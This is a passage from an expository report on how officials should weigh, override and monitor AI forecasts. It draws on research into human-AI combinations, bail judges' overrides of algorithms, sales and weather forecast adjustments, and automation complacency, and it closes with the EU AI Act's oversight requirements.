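The drop among the non-experts could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses probably isn't (*p* = 0.016 in the main analysis). Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing advice is tiring for people who already have a view, so they listen more when they have to weigh it less often.

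Another possible explanation is that the self-rated experts tired of pointless suggestions. On the two decisions where the first system abstained, the other one recommended an alternative that was no better than the best option, even to people who had already chosen well. Accepting advice also doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, and the evidence that the experts' decisions improved is only exploratory. A vendor who wants officials to listen could still try reporting only forecasts that differ materially from the last one.

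### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI, whichever did better alone. They did worse mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and the results were more promising for creating content.

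Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

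The formula predicts this result if people give their own estimates too much weight. Weighting their own view heavily is roughly right when they are more accurate than the AI, but it pulls the final answer away from the AI's estimate when the AI is more accurate. However, the experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, mostly used older systems, and rarely involved forecasting.

Later work on forecasting fits the same pattern so far. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had prompted it to be overconfident. This result doesn't show whether the assisted forecasts were more accurate than the assistant's own.

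Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made both comparisons in a pilot study. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some had help from a language model, and Ming later sorted these participants into three groups by how they had used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

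| | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer ("Automators") | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made ("Validators") | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI ("Cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The Cyborgs' average score was better than that of any of the four models (the best two scored 4.6) but slightly worse than the market's, although Ming reports that they matched or exceeded the market. The difference between the Cyborgs and the four models' average could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). Taken together, the 42 people who had AI help averaged about 13.6, which was slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone, the same pattern as in Vaccaro and colleagues' review.

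The Cyborgs scored higher than the others on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among those with it. These findings are tentative because nine people could come from as few as three teams, and people who chose to reason carefully with the AI may have differed in other ways. The Validators' result should worry officials, because many of them would naturally check their own guess against the AI. With only nine Validators, the plausible range for their score is 20.6 to 42.7, but all of it is worse than the score of people without AI. Ming is preparing a larger replication.

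Combining human and AI estimates can also work without anyone choosing a weight. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people and trained trading programs bet in the same markets on whether 30 scientific findings would replicate. The mixed markets matched or beat program-only markets in four of the six fields, all but marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the exceptions may mean little. The programs were also much simpler than current AI forecasters, so people had more room to improve the estimates.

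### Should an authority's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who recognises an authority should set their own reasons aside or weigh them together with the authority's view. The case for setting them aside began in political philosophy, where Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Roughly, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extends this view to belief. She argues that if a person has good grounds to think an authority is more likely to be right than they are, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons.

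An official who is less accurate than an AI can still improve on the AI's forecast by taking a weighted average of the two. If the official's errors are twice as large as the AI's and independent of them, the official's estimate deserves a weight of 20%. Full deference is justified only if the AI is more accurate and the correlation between their errors is at or near the break-even point, where the official's estimate deserves no weight. People who favor replacing the official's estimate with the AI's commonly cite track records, reasoning that an official who departs from a more accurate forecaster swaps a better forecast for a worse one. This is correct if the official has to pick one of the two forecasts, but not if the official can average them.

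But replacing one's own estimate with the AI's only has to beat the way people actually weigh advice, which is far from ideal. In the example with independent errors, ignoring one's own estimate gives an error variance of 1, giving it the best weight gives 0.8, and giving it the typical weight of 70% gives 2.05. An official who defers completely therefore gives up a possible gain of 0.2 but avoids a likely loss of 1.05. This argument resembles Raz's, and it seems to be the best one for deferring to an AI forecaster today. It would no longer apply to an official who had learned to give their own estimate a weight below 40%.

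*Epistemic authority* (Constantin and Grundmann, 2020) defends replacement differently. It argues that learning an authority's view defeats one's own reasons rather than merely outweighing them, so that they no longer support a conclusion. The formula gives the same result when the AI has already taken into account everything the official knows. Suppose the official's estimate is then the AI's estimate plus some mistakes unrelated to the AI's errors. The covariance of their errors, ρσAσH, equals σA², so the top of the fraction is zero. The official's estimate deserves no weight, however small the extra mistakes are and even if the official's reasons are good.

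The unpublished intelligence report is different because the forecast does not include it. Replacing *every* reason with the AI's view would discard the report and leave the forecast at 7% when it should be 13%. A defender of replacement could reply that the AI is an authority only on the evidence it has seen. That seems right, but a defender who says so concedes most of the opposing view.

Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that people needn't discard good reasons for a view just because an authority shares it. Amin and colleagues give a medical example that supports this. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their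 errors are independent, the chance is 83%. A doctor who replaced their own finding with the AI's, or averaged the two 6.5% estimates, would still estimate 6.5%. That estimate would be correct if the AI had merely repeated the doctor's finding.

Jäger also thinks a good authority should help people understand a subject, not just tell them what to believe. The formula can't test that claim because it measures only accuracy.

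In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority goes badly wrong or abuses their trust. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose views are evidence to weigh with everything else.

The formula ignores this problem because it assumes that σA is the same on every question. Suppose the AI forecaster misreads 1% of questions. When it does, its forecast differs from the official's by more than 50 percentage points 80% of the time, compared with 1% when it reads the question correctly. If the gap is that large, there is about a 45% chance that the AI has misread the question. The official's estimate can therefore help detect misreadings even if it deserves no weight in an average. The gap between 20% and 7% is much smaller and probably common when nothing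 is wrong, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

Raz allows for some such alarms by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. A long sum can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo it. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. An official can defer to the forecaster on how likely a stoppage is and still notice that the forecast is for the wrong pipeline.

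## Deciding when to override

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which any sensible person would override a good formula. A sociologist's equation predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight from his age, subject and personality. It gives a 90% chance that he will, but the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg.

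Ignoring the 90% chance that the professor will go out is an override, which means acting on a probability other than the forecaster's. The override is clearly right here because three conditions hold that rarely occur together. A doctor has seen the fracture, so the broken leg is beyond doubt. It nearly settles the question by itself, and it is so unusual that the equation has no term for it. Lowering the probability from 90% to 1% requires a newly broken leg to be about 900 times as common on evenings when the professor stays in as on evenings when he goes out.

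Little of the evidence that reaches a ministry is that strong, but the gas official can change a decision with much weaker evidence. Raising a forecast from 7% to the 8% threshold requires a fact that is only 1.16 times as common in winters when the flow stops as in winters when it continues. Almost any bad news from the region would be enough. Raising a forecast from 1% to the same threshold requires a fact that is 8.6 times as common.

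Meehl returned to the case 35 years later with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They accepted that a clinician who spots a broken leg can beat the formula. But when clinicians could override a formula, they saw too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. Meehl, Dawes and Faust suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but said nobody had studied this properly.

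### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose 3% of an AI's forecasts are badly wrong, and an overseer flags 60% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of a thousand forecasts, the numbers are:

| | Badly wrong | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 30 | 970 |
| Forecasts the overseer flags | 18 | 97 |

Of the 115 flags, 97 (84%) are mistaken. The overseer is six times as likely to flag a bad forecast as a sound one, but sound forecasts outnumber bad ones 32 to 1.

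Whether the overseer should act on such flags depends on the stakes. Let *b* be the share of forecasts that are badly wrong, *h* the share of those that the overseer flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound forecasts that the overseer flags. If overriding a bad forecast gains *G* on average and overriding a sound one loses *K*, overriding every flagged forecast pays when

*f* < *h* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *G*/*K*.

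If *G* equals *K*, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 1.9%. The overseer would have to cut the rate from 10% to that limit without missing more bad forecasts.

For the gas official, *G* and *K* are rarely equal. Suppose "badly wrong" means the true risk of a stoppage is 30%. Buying the reserve then saves €110 million on average (30% of €500 million, less the €40 million price). If the forecast was sound, the loss from buying depends on how far the forecast was below the threshold.

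| AI's forecast | Average loss from buying if it is sound | Highest false-alarm rate at which overriding pays |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | €5 million | 41% |
| 4% | €20 million | 10% |
| 1% | €35 million | 6% |

An official with a false-alarm rate of 10% should therefore act on a flag when the forecast is 7%, but not when it is 1%. At 4%, acting on the flag makes almost no difference. These limits assume that 3% of forecasts are badly wrong, a share the official can only estimate. If only 1% are badly wrong, the limits fall by about two-thirds.

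Checking flags before acting on them makes the remaining ones much more likely to be right. Suppose the official makes a phone call after every flag, and the call confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the mistaken ones. About 16 of the 18 correct flags and 5 of the 97 mistaken ones are confirmed, so 77% of the remaining flags are right. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, which is low enough to make overriding worthwhile in every row of the table.

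### Whether people step in on the right forecasts

In the example, the overseer flagged bad forecasts more often than sound ones, but real overseers don't always do this. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, reports an online experiment with 292 participants, some of whom could adjust a recommendation before it became their final prediction. They were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and made smaller changes when they did. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions worse. An overseer who behaves like this would do better to treat their own flag as weak evidence that the forecast is sound.

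The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or another participant, so distrust of machines can't explain it. Not looking at the forecast at all is a separate problem, and it becomes more likely when forecasts are nearly always right.

Professionals have done better in some real settings. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of a child-welfare hotline, whose staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information from the call, which may explain why they could recognise errors when the online participants couldn't.

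College advisers seem to have a similar advantage. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University working with an algorithm that identified at-risk students. The advisers learned about money troubles and career plans by talking to the students. About two-thirds of their interventions were of types that passed a statistical test for using such knowledge. Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. The advisers were also choosing how to help a student, which is a different task from correcting a forecast.

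### What happened when judges overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the most careful study of overrides, examines bail decisions in a large city on the US East Coast. An algorithm there recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial by adding up points for facts such as age at first arrest and the number of earlier convictions. The law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

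These overrides are hard to score because a detained defendant has no chance to misbehave. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge was right. The judges also differed in how many people they wanted to release, and a judge who wants to release more will override the algorithm even while agreeing with all its risk estimates.

Angelova and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the court's rota, which gave the judges on a given shift much the same mix of defendants. If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would have been a fair estimate for all defendants. The researchers plotted the release rates of 62 judges against the misconduct rates of the defendants they released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%.

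They then repeated this using only the defendants below a given risk score, to estimate how many people would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released exactly that group. Doing this for many scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate. To solve the second problem, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges weren't penalized for being lenient or strict.

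At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm, which suggests that the gap isn't explained by judges caring more about serious crimes than missed court dates.

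The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out what set good judges apart, the researchers compared a stronger group with a weaker one. The stronger group included every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, so some of its members probably didn't beat it. Its decisions still reduced misconduct by an average of 1.5 points, while the weaker group's decisions raised it by 3.5.

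The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that figure is rough because there were so few judges.

The groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a threat to a witness. In a survey, they also put more weight on race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, drug use and finances.

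Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. A gas official who has just read about an explosion on an unrelated pipeline should probably wait a few days before overriding the AI.

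This evidence comes from one city and one simple algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, finds that judges often override the scores and that there is little evidence on when overriding helps. An AI forecaster that reads hundreds of sources leaves out less information than a points score does, so the official has fewer decisive omissions to find. But reading those sources also exposes the forecaster to fabricated news articles, which can't mislead a points score.

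### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies have been overriding sales forecasts for decades, and they can soon check the results against actual sales. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies whose staff could change a statistical program's output. On average, the companies changed 75% of the forecasts. Many changes were so small that staff seemed to make them mainly to show they were doing their jobs.

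In the three companies that weren't retailers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. If the companies had made only the downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

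Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did well because making one takes nerve. A manager who doubles a forecast expects to have to explain it, and so needs a good reason. If that is right, the size of a change is only a sign of how good the reason for it is. A rule that allowed only large overrides would encourage officials with weak reasons to make their changes bigger.

They attribute the poor upward changes to optimism, which colleagues in marketing encouraged. The gas official probably has a different bias. Failing to prepare for a stoppage would bring more blame than buying unneeded gas, so the official has a reason to raise the probability whatever the evidence.

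At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often trying to estimate a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shelves wouldn't be empty, and they called this estimate a forecast. An official who raises a forecast from 7% to 10% because a stoppage would be dreadful makes the same mistake, and counts the damage twice, because the 8% threshold already allows for it.

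Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales at a large European retailer. On average, planners' adjustments made no difference to accuracy. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large decreases were rarer and more accurate, so large adjustments don't reliably improve a forecast.

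KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that the planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved half of those. They often adjusted for weather or a discount that the AI had already accounted for. But when they had information unavailable to the AI, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%.

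Useful knowledge of this kind seems uncommon. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. People showed little sign of making effective use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant or weak cues, as the weaker judges did.

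Whether to override may also depend on the kind of forecast. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail in which people added most to long-range AI forecasts under low uncertainty, and least to short-range ones under high uncertainty. The gas official looks months ahead but under high uncertainty, so the finding gives no clear guidance in that case.

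### Weather forecasters and their machines

Weather forecasters have worked with computer forecasts since the 1950s and usually find out within days whether they were right to change one. If practice and feedback are enough to make people good at overriding forecasts, weather forecasters should be good at it.

For a long time, human weather forecasters improved on the computer models they consulted. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared the US government's forecasters with those models. Over two decades, the forecasters' next-day predictions of heavy rain were 20–40% better than those of two American models, and 5–15% better than those of the main European one. When forecasters changed a model's temperature forecast by at least 8°F (4.4°C), they generally improved it a lot.

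However, the forecasters failed to beat the best automatic forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Much of the forecasters' skill was in recognising errors that models made repeatedly, and once people can describe such an error, a program can usually correct it. An official who has learned that an AI forecaster underestimates armed conflict should therefore check whether that is still true after every update, or risk correcting an error that the developer has already fixed.

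Hurricane forecasting shows how quickly this can happen. Chalumeau and colleagues found that in 2025 the best AI system still underestimated storms' peak winds. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model was predicting storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It also matched the official forecasts of storm strength.

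The centre's forecasters can see the AI's output before they write their own forecast, so they could have matched its accuracy by copying it. Blending one excellent model with weaker ones would make their forecast less accurate than the AI's even if no forecaster made a foolish change. The comparison also covers only part of one season, which is a small sample. The forecasters still decide when to issue warnings, which depends on both the storm's path and how long people need to prepare, but the case for adjusting the predicted path by hand is now weak.

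### A procedure for overriding

The people who improved forecasts mostly had specific information that the machine lacked. The official should therefore start by writing down the missing fact in a sentence that somebody else could check, such as "A compressor station has broken down, and the spare part will take ten weeks to arrive." "The situation feels tense" is too vague to check. In the compressor example, the official should also confirm the breakdown with the operator and make sure the AI's sources don't mention it.

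Meehl's equation could not take a broken leg into account, but a language model can use such a fact if it is told. So the official should give the fact to the AI and ask for a new forecast. If the forecast rises from 7% to 25%, the official no longer needs to override it. If it stays at 7%, the disagreement is about what the fact means, and the official's case for overriding is weaker than it looked. If the fact is too secret to share with a vendor, the official has to work out the new forecast by hand.

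The next step is to state the new probability. Suppose such a breakdown is five times as common in winters when the flow stops for more than fourteen days. By Bayes' rule, that raises the forecast from 7% to 27%. Writing down the ratio gives colleagues a specific number to dispute, and the new probability shows whether the override would change the decision.

The official should record all of this before the outcome is known:

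| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| AI's forecast | 7% |
| Missing fact | Compressor station out of action, no spare part for ten weeks |
| How the official knows | The operator's engineer, confirmed by a second engineer |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 |
| New probability | 27% |
| Action, and action without the override | Buy the reserve; don't buy |

In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of respondents said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments to forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

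The record should also cover forecasts that the official doubted but followed, because nobody can work out a false-alarm rate from the overrides alone. People can also set a forecast aside without deciding to. Lee and colleagues randomly showed university admissions officers one of two algorithmic scores for each of 19,545 applicants. The two scores put more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet on average a higher score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers may have had good reasons, since they considered more than the score, but a log of declared overrides would not have shown how little the scores affected admissions on average.

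### Scoring the overrides

After the outcome, the official compares the Brier scores of the two probabilities. If the flow stops, moving from 7% to 27% improves the score by 0.332. If it doesn't, the move worsens the score by 0.068. When the best available probability is *q*, the expected improvement from replacing *p* with *r* is

(*p* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)².

Overriding a forecast of *p* with *r* helps on average when the real risk, *q*, is closer to *r* than to *p*. Changing a 7% forecast to 27% therefore helps on average if the real risk is above 17%, the midpoint, even if 27% is too high.

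One outcome is very weak evidence of whether an override was a good decision. If the 27% estimate is exactly right, the official will look foolish in the 73% of such winters when the flow keeps running. An institution that judges overrides by their outcomes will reward luck, and if it punishes the ones that turn out badly, officials will soon stop making them.

It would take many overrides of this kind to show whether they improve on the AI's forecasts. If the official moves the forecast from 7% to 27% and 27% is right each time, the Brier score improves by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.178. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement requires about 155 independent overrides. Larger changes are easier to judge. If the official moves from 7% to 60% and 60% is right each time, about 27 overrides would be enough.

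Overrides that affect the outcome can't be scored this way. If the official overrides the forecast and pays higher transit fees, and the gas keeps flowing, nobody can tell whether the fees worked or the risk was never there. The bail researchers could solve a similar problem because they had 62 judges with comparable cases. A ministry with one pipeline has no such comparison, so it should list these overrides separately and not count them as successes.

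Scoring past overrides can also improve later ones. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from people's adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. If a ministry's past overrides moved forecasts about twice as far as the outcomes justified, a program could halve the next adjustment, though the official would still have to find the fact that the AI's forecast left out.

### Who should be allowed to override

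Seniority is a poor basis for giving someone the power to override, since the better judges had no more experience than the others. A past record is a better basis in principle. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for noise. But the judges averaged about 110 overrides each, which was generally too few to measure an individual's skill reliably. An official who overrides only twice a year will not build up a usable record over a whole career.

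One remedy is to collect practice overrides. Officials could review a few hundred of the AI's forecasts on questions that resolve within weeks, and record where they would depart from them and why. Nobody would act on these overrides, so the exercise would take only the officials' time, and after a year the ministry would know something about whose overrides tend to improve on the AI's forecasts. The questions should resemble the ones each official handles at work, because skill at correcting forecasts about oil prices may not carry over to forecasts about militias.

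Until then, the official should need a second person's agreement before overriding the AI. That person should confirm that the fact is true, that the AI lacked it and that the likelihood ratio is defensible. A general opinion about the pipeline would only add another estimate of unknown quality. The second person also shouldn't want the reserve, as the head of the department that would manage it might. The hotline staff needed approval too and still overrode wrong scores, so requiring approval doesn't stop every good override. If there is no time to find a second person, the official can take a step that is easy to reverse, such as paying a small fee to keep the reserve offer open for a week.

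A ministry could go further and ban overrides. The evidence from bail and sales suggests that a ban would often improve the average forecast, and it would make sense for an official who has no information beyond the news that the AI reads. But it would also discard information like that about the compressor station, along with whatever the best tenth of overseers can add. It might also reduce the use of good forecasts. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66% of people chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person when they could not change its answer, and the share rose by seven percentage points when they could.

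A ban on overrides would also hold the official responsible for a decision that the AI's forecast had in effect determined. If a ministry wants the forecast to determine the decision, it should set the rule itself, such as "buy the reserve whenever the forecast is above 8%", and hold whoever signed the rule responsible for the result.

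## Staying alert when the forecast is nearly always right

An official can override a bad forecast only after noticing that something is wrong with it, and noticing problems gets harder as forecasts improve. Someone who has read two hundred sound forecasts in a row may look at the next one just long enough to find the number.

Psychologists describe two forms of this problem. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it is usually right, as when a gas official never opens the articles behind the 7% forecast. Automation bias is following the system's output instead of other available evidence, as when the official has read the engineer's message about the broken compressor station but acts on the 7% anyway.

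In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both problems and explained them largely in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Bias, such as following a wrong automated instruction, can occur because a person didn't look at the contrary evidence, discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in.

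### Missed failures in simulated cockpits

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the varying one. The constant group included people whose system had low reliability throughout, so a high success rate can't be the whole explanation, and consistency seems to matter too.

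When people only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The gas official is rarely in that position, because the forecast is one of many things they have to deal with in a day.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks that included responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible but the gauges were always accurate.

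| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that results like those in the first row should cause alarm about cockpit design. However, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would raise the total number of correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than about a fifth of events. But this total counts every event equally, and an official who misses one serious error about the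 gas supply may lose far more than the small gains are worth.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six wrong instructions, so a belief that the aid was infallible doesn't explain why the students followed it.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

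The aid in that experiment failed on 12% of events, and a good forecaster may go badly wrong much less often. Airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are rarely present. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting one, so they raise fewer false alarms but also miss a larger share of the targets. Some misses are slips from answering too quickly, which people can often correct if given the chance. That is a reason to leave an hour between reading a forecast and acting on it.

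The effect can be much larger for the rarest targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so less careful looking may not explain the whole difference.

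The comparison with forecasting is imperfect, because a knife is visible in the image but a forecast can be wrong without any visible mistake. An official who reads carefully can find a misread question or a source counted three times, but can't tell from reading that a 7% forecast should have been 9%.

### Recruiters who had better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes professionals less careful. He hired 181 recruiters to each review 44 applications for a job that needed mathematical ability and decide whom to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.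 The recruiters practised on twelve applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without feedback.

| | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% right | 20 |
| Less accurate AI | 75% right | 75% right | 30 |
| More accurate AI | 85% right | 74% right | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% right | 85% right | 19 |

The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.5), although people often cite this study as evidence that professionals do worse with better AI. On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, those with the less accurate AI scored about 0.2 points higher, which is borderline (*p* is 0.05 or 0.06). The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent about 50% longer on each application, while those with the better AI spent no longer than recruiters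 who had no AI.

Dell'Acqua's figures suggest that the recruiters' main problem was rejecting good advice rather than paying too little attention, although Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may sometimes get better results from a worse AI. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right about ten percentage points more often if they had copied it every time, and those with a perfect AI were still wrong on about 15% of applications. More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than the others did, apparently because they were readier to trust their own judgement.

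His theoretical case for a worse AI also assumes that people who make an effort always get the right answer. In his model, a useless AI therefore leads to perfect decisions, because people have to do all the work themselves. The assumption doesn't fit forecasting, since a gas official who works hard on a forecast may still be less accurate than the AI.

Language models may add to the problem because they write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They had three language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade. Incident reports can't show how often people rely on AI too much, since nobody reports overreliance that does no harm.

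Attempts to help people judge when to rely on AI advice have had mixed results in experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Attempts to improve this had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results are weak evidence about officials who have read an AI's forecasts every week for years.

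### Why probabilities make it harder

A pilot who doubts a warning can look at the gauge, and a screener can open the bag, but the gas official has to wait until spring and even then learns very little about whether the forecast was sound. Suppose again that 3% of the AI's forecasts are badly wrong, and that when a 7% forecast is one of them, the true risk is 30%. If the gas keeps flowing, the chance that this forecast was badly wrong falls, by Bayes' rule, from 3% to 2.3%. If the gas stops, the chance rises to only 12%, so the forecast was probably sound in either case.

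Officials who don't check a forecast will also usually face no consequences, even if it is badly wrong. When the true risk is 30%, for example, nothing happens in 70% of winters. In the vendor's record, 388 of the 400 events with a 3% forecast didn't happen. Somebody who read 3% as "no" would have thought all 388 of those forecasts were right, including 35 of the 40 about armed conflict, for which 3% was far too low.

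The official can get faster feedback on the facts behind the forecast, such as whether there is artillery near the pipeline.

Checking less can be sensible as a forecaster improves. Suppose a thorough check costs €1,000 of staff time and catches 60% of badly wrong forecasts. If 3% of forecasts are badly wrong, a check catches a bad forecast 1.8% of the time, so it is worth doing whenever catching the error would save more than about €56,000. For the gas reserve, where buying in time saves €110 million on average if the true risk is 30%, the check is worth about €2 million. It would still be worth €66,000 if only one forecast in a thousand were badly wrong. An official may be using time well by no longer checking forecasts for minor purchases, but it would be a mistake to stop checking the forecast for the reserve, however good the AI's record is.

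### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

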